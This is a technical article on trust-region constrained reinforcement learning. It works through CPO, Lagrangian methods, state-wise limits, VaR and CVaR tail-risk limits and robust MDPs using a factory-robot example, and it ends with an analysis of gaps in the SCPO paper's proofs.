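# Trust-region reinforcement learning with state-wise, tail-risk and worst-case cost limits

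## Constrained reinforcement learning and the trust-region update

Reinforcement learning trains a program to act by trial and error in an environment, usually a simulated one. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm or danger, and sets a limit on it. In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed it as the standard formalism for safe exploration, which means learning by trial and error without unacceptable damage.

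In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) presented CPO as the first general-purpose algorithm to guarantee that a neural network nearly satisfies its cost limit at every stage of training. CPO changes the network in small steps. A family of later methods keeps the small steps but changes what the limit applies to.

### Policies, costs and the constrained Markov decision process

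Suppose a robot has to cross a factory floor to a charging station. Some patches of the floor are hazard zones, where people work. At each step the robot observes a *state* (its position, its speed and the distance to the nearest zone) and takes an *action* (a push on its wheels). A *policy* $\pi$ gives every action a probability in every state; here it is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. An *episode* is one crossing, which ends when the robot arrives or after 500 steps. The *reward* $r_t$ is the distance the robot gains toward the station at step $t$. The *cost* $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is inside a hazard zone at that step and 0 otherwise.

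Most of the theory *discounts* the future: it multiplies whatever happens at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Achiam and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.995$. At that value a step in a hazard zone counts in full at the start of the crossing, about 0.61 after 100 steps and about 0.08 after 500. The discounted sum of costs over one episode is the *cost return*. Its average over episodes, and the corresponding average for reward, are

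$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big], \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

A *Markov decision process* is the formal description of such a task: the states, the actions, the reward, the distribution of starting states, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more costs, each with a *cost limit* $d$. With a single cost the problem is

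$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

A limit on the cost is easier to set than a fixed penalty, which subtracts a chosen multiple of the cost from the reward. The limit is easier to interpret because it is in the units of the cost itself. With $d = 5$, the robot may spend, on average, the equivalent of five early steps per crossing in the zones. A suitable multiple for the penalty is harder to choose. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed penalties with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle and incurred cost for leaving a safe strip. The robot incurred very high costs with a multiple of 1, and with a multiple of 5 it avoided the cost but never learned to earn any reward.

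### Advantages and the surrogate

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to estimate which actions were better or worse than usual. The *value* $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average future reward from state $s$ when the robot follows $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same average when the robot first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The *advantage* is the difference, $A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$. The same definitions apply to cost. Turning toward a hazard zone typically has a positive cost advantage because it brings more cost than the policy's average in that state, while turning away typically has a negative one. These functions are not known exactly, so the algorithm trains a *critic*, a second neural network that predicts future reward or future cost, and estimates advantages from its predictions and the recorded episodes.

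Advantages are useful because of an exact identity between any two policies. If $\rho_{\pi}$ is the discounted distribution of the states that $\pi$ visits, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

We can't know $\rho_{\pi'}$ without running the new policy, because it depends on which parts of the floor that policy visits. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) replaces $\rho_{\pi'}$ with $\rho_{\pi}$, the states in the data already collected, and reweights the recorded actions by how much more or less likely the new policy makes them. The result is a *surrogate*, an estimate of a new policy's reward or cost from data that the current policy gathered. At the current policy, the surrogate matches the true quantity in both value and slope, so it is accurate for a small enough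 change of policy, but this match doesn't show how small the change must be.

The usual measure of change is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. In one state it is

$$D_{KL}(\pi' \| \pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s) \log \frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)},$$

which is zero when both policies assign the same probabilities and grows as they part. For a robot that turns left or right with equal probability, a shift to 57% left is a divergence of about 0.01.

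Schulman and colleagues proved that the reward surrogate, minus a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state, is a lower bound on the new policy's true reward. Maximizing this bound at each update never makes the policy worse. But the theoretical penalty makes the steps very small, so they dropped it and limited the divergence to $\delta$ instead. They also averaged the divergence over the visited states, because a separate limit in every state is impractical. The policies within this limit form the *trust region*, and the algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), picks the one with the highest surrogate reward.

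### The CPO update and its two bounds

CPO adds the cost limit to that choice. From the current policy $\pi_k$, the next policy is

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\;& J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d, \\
& \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta,
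\end{aligned}$$

where the bar marks the average over the states that $\pi_k$ visits. The first line is the reward surrogate without its constant terms. The second is the cost surrogate: the average cost return now, plus the predicted change. Suppose the robot's average cost return is 4 and the limit is 5. A candidate policy that cuts a corner closer to a hazard zone has an average cost advantage of 0.004. With $\gamma = 0.995$ the factor in front is 200, the predicted cost return is 4.8, and the candidate is admissible. At an average cost advantage of 0.006 the prediction would be 5.2 and CPO would have to look elsewhere.

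Achiam and colleagues proved two bounds for each such update. Let $A_{\max}$ be the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy over all states, with a superscript for reward or cost. Then

$$J_R(\pi_{k+1}) \ge J_R(\pi_k) - \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}^{R}}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,A_{\max}^{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

One update can lose only a bounded amount of reward and exceed the cost limit by only a bounded amount. Both error terms scale with the square root of the radius $\delta$, so for a given $A_{\max}$, dividing $\delta$ by four halves them. They also grow very fast as $\gamma$ nears 1.

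These bounds are weaker than a guarantee that reward rises and cost stays under the limit. Achiam and colleagues derived an update with that stronger property by building a margin for the surrogate's error into both the objective and the constraint, but its steps are too small to be useful when $\gamma$ is close to 1. CPO drops the margins to take larger steps. The proof of the reward bound also requires the current policy to meet the cost limit, because it relies on the algorithm being able to keep that policy, at a surrogate gain of zero. Both bounds treat advantages and average costs as known, so they leave out the error from estimating these quantities on a finite batch of episodes, as Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*.

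### Approximation, line search and recovery

A network with thousands of parameters makes the exact update too expensive, so the implementation solves a simpler problem. It replaces both surrogates by straight-line approximations around the current parameters, with slopes $g$ for reward and $b$ for cost, and the KL divergence by a quadratic with matrix $H$. The step $x = \theta - \theta_k$ then solves

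$$\max_x\; g^{\top}x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}x \le 0, \quad \tfrac12 x^{\top}Hx \le \delta,$$

where $c = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit (negative when there is room to spare). With one cost this problem has a closed-form solution. The solution involves the inverse of $H$, which is far too large to compute; the conjugate gradient method gets around this, since, as the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it needs only products of the matrix with vectors.

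The proposed step may still violate the constraints, because the real surrogates and divergence are curved. A *backtracking line search* therefore tries the full step, checks the sampled cost surrogate and KL divergence, and shortens the step until the checks pass. The settings have changed little since 2017. *RECREG* (2026) lists a radius of 0.01, the value Achiam and colleagues used, with 15 line-search steps and a decay factor of 0.8. The search only compares surrogates from the same batch of data, so even after a step passes, the robot's cost may still exceed $d$ the next time it crosses the floor.

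Sometimes no step works. If the robot's cost return is so far above the limit that no policy in the trust region can bring it back (in the approximate problem, $c > 0$ and $c^2 / b^{\top}H^{-1}b > 2\delta$), CPO takes a *recovery step*,

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\; H^{-1}b,$$

again with a line search. This is the step that lowers the approximate cost as much as the trust region permits, and reward plays no part in it. The bound on excess cost does not cover it either, since that bound assumes a policy that satisfies the constraints of the update.

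Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, constructed a small case in which ignoring reward permanently limits how much the policy can earn. In terms of the robot, the only way to the station is a corridor with a hazard on one side, and the cost limit is zero. The best policy enters the corridor and avoids the hazard. An untrained policy sometimes enters and sometimes hits the hazard once inside, so entering has an expected cost. The quickest way to reduce that cost is to enter less often, so the updates never raise the probability of entering above its starting value. If the untrained robot enters half the time, its reward can never exceed half of what a perfectly safe policy could earn. The example assumes an idealized CPO with no estimation error, so more data would not solve the problem. The problem does depend on the zero limit, and a positive limit would leave the robot some room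 to enter and learn.

Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors to push the cost over the limit, so they built in a safety factor. In most of their experiments, they constrained the sum of the cost and a learned prediction of the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next several steps. The added term also gives a warning before the robot reaches an unsafe zone, whereas the plain cost gives no signal until the robot is inside.

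### The Lagrangian alternative

The standard rival is much simpler. A *Lagrangian method* subtracts the cost from the reward, as the fixed penalty does, but adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ as training goes on:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big).$$

While the robot's average cost return is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and the penalty for each step in a hazard zone grows. Once the cost return is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of constraint violation. The method requires only a small code change to an existing algorithm, which runs as before but on the combined advantage $A_R - \lambda A_C$. Using TRPO as that algorithm gives TRPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian instead uses proximal policy optimization,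 which is related to TRPO but needs less computation and discourages large policy changes by clipping the objective.

CPO also has a multiplier on cost, which it obtains by solving its approximate problem. CPO computes this multiplier afresh at every update to fit the current limit, while a Lagrangian method carries its multiplier over and adjusts it at the learning rate $\eta$, so the correction lags. If $\eta$ is too small, the robot breaks the limit for a long time before the multiplier is high enough; if $\eta$ is too large, the multiplier overshoots and the robot becomes too cautious. Starting with a high multiplier does not reliably solve this. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept their simplest robot within the limit but could reduce reward substantially. They also argued that the multiplier can fall during training and then be too low when the robot discovers a riskier behaviour.

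A common fix uses a PID controller from engineering, which reacts to the current error, its rate of change and the accumulated error. *CSPO* (2026) notes that this is meant to damp the oscillation but adds more settings to tune. A newer controller, in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them, and includes the plain and PID updates as special cases. Neither controller gives the Lagrangian method a counterpart to CPO's per-update bound on cost. This does not settle how much that bound helps in practice or which method does better on benchmarks.

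### What a limit on the average leaves uncontrolled

CPO and the usual Lagrangian methods both limit the average cost return over many episodes. Suppose the limit is $d = 5$, each step in a hazard zone has a cost of 1, and there is no discounting. One robot spends five steps in a hazard zone on every crossing. Another avoids the zones on 95 crossings out of 100 but gets stuck in one for 100 steps on each of the other five. Both average exactly 5 and so satisfy the constraint, and nothing in the CPO update favors either one. Where a single bad run can destroy the machine, for example, Tangri and Calliess consider the natural requirement to be a limit on the probability that an episode's cost return exceeds a threshold.

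Single steps are even less constrained. If the cost rose with the robot's speed inside the zone instead of being 0 or 1, a total of 5 could be many slow intrusions or one fast one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) show in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that if the expected cost of every step stays under a per-step limit $w$, then the average cost return over steps 0 to $H$ stays under $w\,(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)$, but limiting the total does not keep every step under $w$. Discounting loosens the control further, because a collision near the end of a 500-step crossing adds only about a twelfth of its cost to the total.

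Whether this matters depends on what the cost represents. Wagner and colleagues consider an average limit appropriate for battery use or wear, where light days offset heavy ones, but misaligned with the goal when any nonzero cost is a catastrophe. The factory robot belongs in the second group if there are people in the hazard zones.

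## Choosing what the cost limit applies to

A cost limit restricts one number calculated from the costs of many episodes, and whoever sets the limit has to choose which number to restrict. CPO restricts the average cost return. Its successors restrict the highest cost in an episode, the share of episodes over a limit, or the average cost of the worst episodes. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews seven common formulations and finds that researchers had written many algorithms for them but had rarely analyzed how the formulations relate. These relations matter because a policy can satisfy one limit and violate another.

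### Two policies with acceptable averages

Suppose the cost of a step in a hazard zone now rises with the robot's speed, from 1 at walking pace to 22 at full speed, and there is no discounting. Under policy A, the robot always drives at walking pace. On 90 crossings out of 100, it spends 10 steps in the zones, for a cost return of 10. On the other 10 crossings, it gets stuck and spends 100 steps there, for a cost return of 100. Under policy B, the robot cuts across the corner of one zone at full speed on every crossing, which takes one step, for a cost return of 22.

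Suppose the limit on total cost is $d = 25$ and the per-step limit is $w = 1$. The average cost return is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 19$ for A and 22 for B, so both policies satisfy CPO's constraint. However, an operator worried about long blockages would still reject A, and one worried about a high-speed collision would reject B.

The mean is the usual choice partly because it is easy to compute with. Kim and Oh (2022), in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, note that it lets a critic learn future cost by the same recursion as future reward. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a Lagrangian method can also merge cost and reward into one signal. The highest cost of an episode and the tail statistics do not add up over steps in this way, so each successor to CPO needs a way to work around this.

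### Limits on single steps

A *state-wise constraint* applies to the cost at each step rather than to the episode's total cost. Its strictest form is a hard limit, $c_t \le w$ at every step of every episode. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. One mistake breaks the glass, however careful the robot is at other steps.

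Trust-region methods do not enforce the hard limit. In the paper on state-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO), Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee it during training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. They ask for less, namely that the *expected* cost of each step stays under the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c_t] \le w \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This still amounts to a separate constraint for each step, and the computation grows almost with the cube of the episode's length. SCPO therefore restricts a single number, the expected highest cost of an episode,

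$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\max_t c_t\big] \le w,$$

and keeps a running record of the highest cost so far, which turns the maximum into a sum.

Policy A satisfies all of these limits at $w = 1$, since no step costs more than 1. Policy B violates the hard limit, and its expected highest cost is 22, so it also violates the limit on the expected highest cost. Whether B satisfies the limit on the expected cost of each step depends on when the robot reaches the corner. If the robot always reaches it at step 50, the expected cost of that step is 22 and B violates the limit. If the starting position varies so that the robot is equally likely to reach the corner at any of 50 different steps, the expected cost of each of those steps is $22/50 = 0.44$. B then satisfies the limit, although every crossing still includes a step that costs 22.

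Zhao and colleagues present the limit on the expected highest cost as another way to write the limit on each step. The two are equivalent for hard limits, because every step's cost stays under $w$ exactly when the highest one does. For expected costs, the limit on the highest cost is stricter. An episode's highest cost is at least as large as the cost of any given step, so keeping its expectation under $w$ also keeps every step's expected cost under $w$. The converse is false, as policy B with varied timing shows. SCPO therefore restricts the policy more than its original problem requires, but in the safe direction.

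SCPO's constraint still averages the highest cost over episodes, so it is much weaker than the rule about the glass. If the highest cost is 0 on 99 crossings and 100 on one, the average is exactly 1 and the policy passes. The two are equivalent only when $w = 0$, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if (almost) all of them are zero.

### Limits on the worst episodes

The *value-at-risk* (VaR) of a policy is the smallest cost that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. With $C$ for the cost return of one episode,

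$$\mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min\{z : P(C > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

Keeping VaR under $d$ is the same as requiring that at most a share $\alpha$ of episodes cost more than $d$, which engineers call a *chance constraint*. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.1$, exactly 10% of crossings cost more than 10, so VaR is 10, well under $d$, and A passes. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the 10% of crossings that cost 100 exceed the allowed 5%, so VaR rises to 100 and A fails. Policy B has a VaR of 22 at both values of $\alpha$.

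VaR does not depend on how bad the excluded episodes are. If the robot under policy A got stuck for 400 steps instead of 100, VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would still be 10, while the average cost return would rise to 49. In *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) consider VaR particularly useful when failure is well defined, such as a collision with an obstacle. If all failures are equally bad, counting them is enough. Chow and colleagues also leave out discounting when they limit VaR, because in many engineering problems a later threat is as serious as an immediate one.

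In a problem such as managing a portfolio, where rare losses can differ enormously in size, they prefer the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR). *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) defines it as the mean total cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. For policy A at $\alpha = 0.1$ these are the 10 crossings on which the robot gets stuck, so CVaR is 100 and A fails by a wide margin. For policy B it is 22, and B passes. The formal definition is

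$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - \nu,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The minimum occurs at $\nu = \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C)$. The second term is then the average excess over VaR in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. For policy A this gives $10 + (0.1 \times 90)/0.1 = 100$, as before.

The formula also handles ties, which are common when a program computes CVaR from a finite batch of episodes. At $\alpha = 0.2$, VaR for policy A is still 10, and the worst 20 crossings in 100 are the 10 that cost 100 and 10 of those that cost 10. Their average is 55. Averaging only the crossings above VaR would give 100, and averaging every crossing at or above VaR would give 19. Krokhmal, Uryasev and Palmquist, in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, give the general rule that CVaR is a weighted average of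 VaR and the losses beyond it, and in this example the weights are one half each.

When the tail share $\alpha$ is 1, CVaR is the mean cost return, and limiting it gives CPO's constraint. As $\alpha$ falls toward zero, CVaR approaches the highest cost return that any episode can have.

Papers use $\alpha$ for different quantities, which can cause serious mistakes in configuring a method. Chow and colleagues use it for the confidence level, so their 0.9 corresponds to a tail share of 0.1. Kim and Oh use it for the confidence level in their general definition of CVaR, but for the tail share in the formula they compute with, which assumes a normal distribution. Entering 0.9 instead of 0.1 in that formula would make the margin above the mean one ninth of the correct size.

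The results for the two policies are as follows.

| Statistic | Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost return | 25 | 19, passes | 22, passes |
| Largest expected cost of any one step | 1 | at most 1, passes | 22 with fixed timing, fails; 0.44 with varied timing, passes |
| Expected highest cost of an episode | 1 | 1, passes | 22, fails |
| VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 25 | 10, passes | 22, passes |
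| VaR at $\alpha = 0.05$ | 25 | 100, fails | 22, passes |
| CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 25 | 100, fails | 22, passes |

### Which limits imply which

CVaR is never below the mean, so a policy that keeps CVaR under $d$ also meets CPO's limit at the same $d$. It keeps VaR under $d$ too, because CVaR is never below VaR at the same tail share. But a policy can keep VaR under $d$ without keeping CVaR under $d$, as policy A does at $\alpha = 0.1$. Tangri and Calliess use Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail using only the mean and variance, to define a smaller set of policies inside the set that CVaR permits.

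Satisfying the limit on the mean does not guarantee satisfying the limit on VaR, or vice versa. Policy A satisfies the limit on the mean but fails on VaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, while the version that gets stuck for 400 steps satisfies VaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ but fails on the mean. A low enough limit on the mean does control the tail, though. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. With a cost of 1 for every step in a zone and no discounting, $d = 0.05$ therefore keeps the robot from entering a zone on more than 5% of crossings. But the mean also depends on how long the robot stays, so if each intrusion lasts 10 steps, the limit allows one on only 0.5% of crossings.

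In the example's settings, meeting a state-wise limit does not guarantee meeting a tail limit, or vice versa. Policy A passes every state-wise limit but fails on CVaR, and policy B with fixed timing does the reverse. No single limit is the strictest for every purpose, and an operator who wants to exclude both policies has to impose two limits.

Wachi and colleagues show that per-step limits can express a hard limit on the total if they change during the episode. If a crossing may cost at most 25 and the robot has already incurred 20, the next step may cost at most 5. Staying within the remaining budget at every step is equivalent to staying within the total. They make the same argument for CPO's average limit, with the *expected* remaining budget as the limit for each step. The earlier finding that a limit on the total leaves single steps free still holds, because the expected remaining budget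 depends on the policy and so can't be set in advance as a fixed number like $w$.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Many papers in this field promise safety in the worst case, and readers can easily take this for a stronger promise than it is.

CPO's worst-case bound limits how far the average cost return can exceed $d$ after one update. Because this is an average, a robot could stay within the bound and still get stuck on one crossing in ten. SCPO's worst-case bound is the same, except that it applies to the expected highest cost instead of the average cost return.

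Kim and Oh use "worst case" to mean the worst episodes under a given policy, so they limit CVaR instead of the mean. Tangri and Calliess use the phrase for both the tail of the cost distribution and the violation that one update can cause.

The third meaning is the worst plausible environment. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulator assumes, statistics computed in the simulator will be wrong. A *robust* Markov decision process replaces the single set of transition probabilities with a range of plausible ones and evaluates a policy under the worst of them.

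Limiting the average cost of the worst episodes is equivalent to limiting the expected cost in the worst of a certain set of environments. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) consider an adversary who can multiply each transition probability by a factor, as long as the product of the factors along any episode is at most a budget $\eta$. They prove that the highest expected cost return the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost return at $\alpha = 1/\eta$. With a budget of 10, the adversary can make the crossings on which policy A gets stuck ten times as likely, so that they make up all crossings instead of a tenth. A's expected cost return is then 100, which is its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ in the original environment.

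This means a limit on CVaR protects somewhat against errors in the simulator, but less than the word "robust" suggests. The budget prevents the adversary from choosing the worst change at every step, which Chow and colleagues regard as an advantage because planning for that would be very conservative. The adversary can also only multiply probabilities, so an event that is impossible in the simulator stays impossible, and a limit on CVaR offers no protection against skidding if the simulated robot can never skid.

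### From requirement to limit

Requiring a limit to hold with certainty usually lowers reward, as Wachi and colleagues point out, because fewer policies satisfy it. The user also has to decide when the limit must hold. If a violation during training would be disastrous, the trust-region methods are a poor fit outside a simulator. Wachi and colleagues note that CPO does not guarantee safety during training or after convergence, despite its bound on each update. According to the survey of state-wise methods by Zhao and colleagues, methods that keep every intermediate policy safe rely either on substantial prior knowledge of the environment or on a safe initial policy from which to explore gradually, and both approaches restrict exploration.

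| Requirement | Limit to impose | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Wear or energy use stays within a budget over many episodes | Average cost return at most $d$ | Rare, very costly episodes; single costly steps |
| At most a share $\alpha$ of episodes fail, and all failures are about equally bad | VaR at most $d$ | How far the failed episodes exceed $d$ |
| Bad episodes differ in severity, and their average severity matters | CVaR at most $d$ | Single costly steps within an acceptable total |
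| The load at each moment, averaged over many episodes, stays low | Expected cost of each step at most $w$ | Peaks that come at unpredictable times |
| The peak within an episode is low on average | Expected highest cost at most $w$ | Rare extreme peaks; long runs of small costs |
| No episode may ever exceed its budget | Hard limit $d$ on every episode's total | How the cost is spread within the budget |
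| No step may ever exceed a threshold, as with collisions or the glass | Hard limit $w$ on every step | The total of many permitted small costs |
| The policy must stay safe if the environment differs from the simulator | Any of these limits, imposed over a set of plausible environments | Environments outside the set |

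## Limiting the highest cost in an episode

State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO) limits the expected highest cost in an episode, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\max_t c_t] \le w$. CPO's analysis only works for quantities that add up over the steps of an episode, so Zhao and colleagues use a running record of past costs to rewrite the maximum as a sum.

### Turning a maximum into a sum

Let $M_t$ be the highest cost the robot has incurred before step $t$, starting from $M_0 = 0$. SCPO adds this number to the state, so the policy and the critics receive the pair $\hat s_t = (s_t, M_t)$. At each step it then charges only the amount by which the cost sets a new record:

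$$D_t = \max(c_t - M_t,\, 0), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + D_t.$$

Zhao and colleagues call the result a *maximum Markov decision process*. For example, a robot crosses the factory floor in five steps, and the cost in a hazard zone rises with its speed.

| Step | Cost $c_t$ | Highest cost so far $M_t$ | Increment $D_t$ | Increments from this step on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
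| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The costs add up to 17. The increments add up to 8, which is the highest cost of the crossing.

$M$ has to be part of the state because the increment depends on the past. A cost of 5 at the last step adds nothing if the robot has already incurred 8, but it adds 5 if the crossing was free of cost until then. With $M$ in the state, $D$ is an ordinary cost, and the expected highest cost is an ordinary cost return:

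$$J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} D_t\Big].$$

This sum has no discount. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a record at step 300 would count for only 5% of its size, and the total would no longer equal the maximum. Without a discount, the analysis needs episodes of limited length, here steps 0 to $H$.

A robot that has already incurred a cost of 8 can incur any cost up to 8 later in the episode without increasing $J_D$. This matters most when the cost is either 0 or 1, as in a collision. Only the first collision then counts, and $J_D$ is the probability that an episode contains a collision. A limit of $w = 0.05$ permits collisions in at most 5% of episodes, but it treats a robot that brushes a pillar once the same as one that leans on it for the rest of the episode. Limiting the duration of contact as well requires a second limit, on the total cost. *POCE* (2024) uses the maximum Markov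 decision process to learn from a fixed dataset under both kinds of limit.

The limit on $J_D$ is stricter than the limit on each step's expected cost, as the example of policy B with varied timing showed. The difference grows with the length of the episode. If a cost of 1 falls on exactly one of two equally likely steps, each step's expected cost is 0.5, while the expected highest cost is 1. With 1,000 equally likely steps, the expected highest cost is 1,000 times each step's expected cost.

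### How the CPO analysis carries over

The exact identity behind CPO's bounds holds for any quantity that is a sum over steps, because the values of successive states then cancel along the episode. The expected highest cost now has that form, so

$$J_D(\pi') - J_D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \bar d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_D^{\pi}(\hat s, a)\big], \qquad \bar d^{\pi}(\hat s) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} P(\hat s_t = \hat s \mid \pi).$$

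The weight $\bar d^{\pi}(\hat s)$ is the expected number of visits to $\hat s$ in an episode. These weights add up to $H+1$, one for each step, rather than to 1 as in a probability distribution, so an "expectation" over $\bar d^{\pi}$ is a total over the episode.

As in CPO, the surrogate uses the states that the current policy visited instead. Theorem 1 of the SCPO paper bounds the resulting error:

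$$J_D(\pi') - J_D(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat s \sim \bar d^{\pi},\, a \sim \pi'}\Big[A_D^{\pi}(\hat s, a) + 2(H+1)\,A_{\max}^{D}\, D_{TV}(\pi' \| \pi)[\hat s]\Big].$$

The *total variation* $D_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If a robot goes from turning left 50% of the time to 57%, $D_{TV}$ is 0.07.

Replacing one set of states with the other changes the result by at most $A_{\max}^{D}$ times the difference in visits. The proof then bounds that difference. Where the policies differ, the robot may take a different action, which can change every state that follows. Each unit of total variation therefore changes the visits by at most $2(H+1)$. Zhao and colleagues prove the inequality for a discount factor below 1 and then let the factor approach 1. Both sides are continuous in the discount factor, so the inequality also holds at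 1. CPO's theorem doesn't cover this case because its error term has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator. In SCPO's bound, the episode length takes the place of CPO's $1/(1-\gamma)$.

### What the two propositions establish

The SCPO update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;& \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_R^{\pi_k}(\hat s,a)\big] \\
\text{subject to}\;& J_D(\pi_k) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim \bar d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_D^{\pi_k}(\hat s,a)\big] + 2(H+1)\,A_{\max}^{D}\sqrt{\delta/2} \;\le\; w, \\
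& \mathbb{E}_{\hat s\sim \bar d^{\pi_k}}\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)[\hat s]\big] \le \delta,
\end{aligned}$$

where $d^{\pi_k}$ is the discounted distribution of states. The third term of the cost constraint is the margin for the surrogate's error that Achiam and colleagues dropped from CPO. With the margin in place, Zhao and colleagues can state a stronger result than CPO's. Their Proposition 1 is that every policy produced by this update satisfies $J_D(\pi_{k+1}) \le w$, with no error term on the right.

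The proof has a gap. To get from the total variation in Theorem 1 to the KL divergence in the trust region, Zhao and colleagues use an inequality from the CPO paper, $\mathbb{E}[D_{TV}] \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 \mathbb{E}[D_{KL}]}$. This is correct for CPO, whose state weights add up to 1. SCPO's weights add up to $H+1$, and the correct inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar d}\big[D_{TV}\big] \le \sqrt{\tfrac{H+1}{2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\bar d}\big[D_{KL}\big]}.$$

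If a policy update raises a robot's probability of moving left from 50% to 57% at each of 1,000 steps, the total variation adds up to 70 over the episode and the KL divergence to about 9.8. The inequality in the SCPO paper would limit the summed total variation to at most 2.2, while the corrected inequality allows 70.

For episodes of 1,000 steps, the margin in the update is therefore too small by a factor of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The shortfall is larger in the implementation, which limits the average KL divergence over the sampled states instead of the total over an episode. The margin would then have to be $2(H+1)^2 A_{\max}^{D}\sqrt{\delta/2}$, or 1,000 times the one in the paper, and would probably rule out almost every useful update. So Proposition 1 lacks a valid proof for the update as written, though this does not show that SCPO's updates break the limit.

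Proposition 2 states that one update can lower the expected return by at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma A_{\max}^{R}/(1-\gamma)$. The denominator should be $(1-\gamma)^2$, because the last inequality before the proposition in the appendix contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ twice. CPO's bound has the same denominator, so the large improvement that the paper's formula suggests is not real. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor in the experiments, the possible loss is 100 times what the formula gives. As in CPO, the argument also requires the current policy to meet the limit.

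### The procedure as run

In the experiments, SCPO collects 30,000 steps before each update. It computes the update with the same approximations as CPO and differs mainly in one of its critics.

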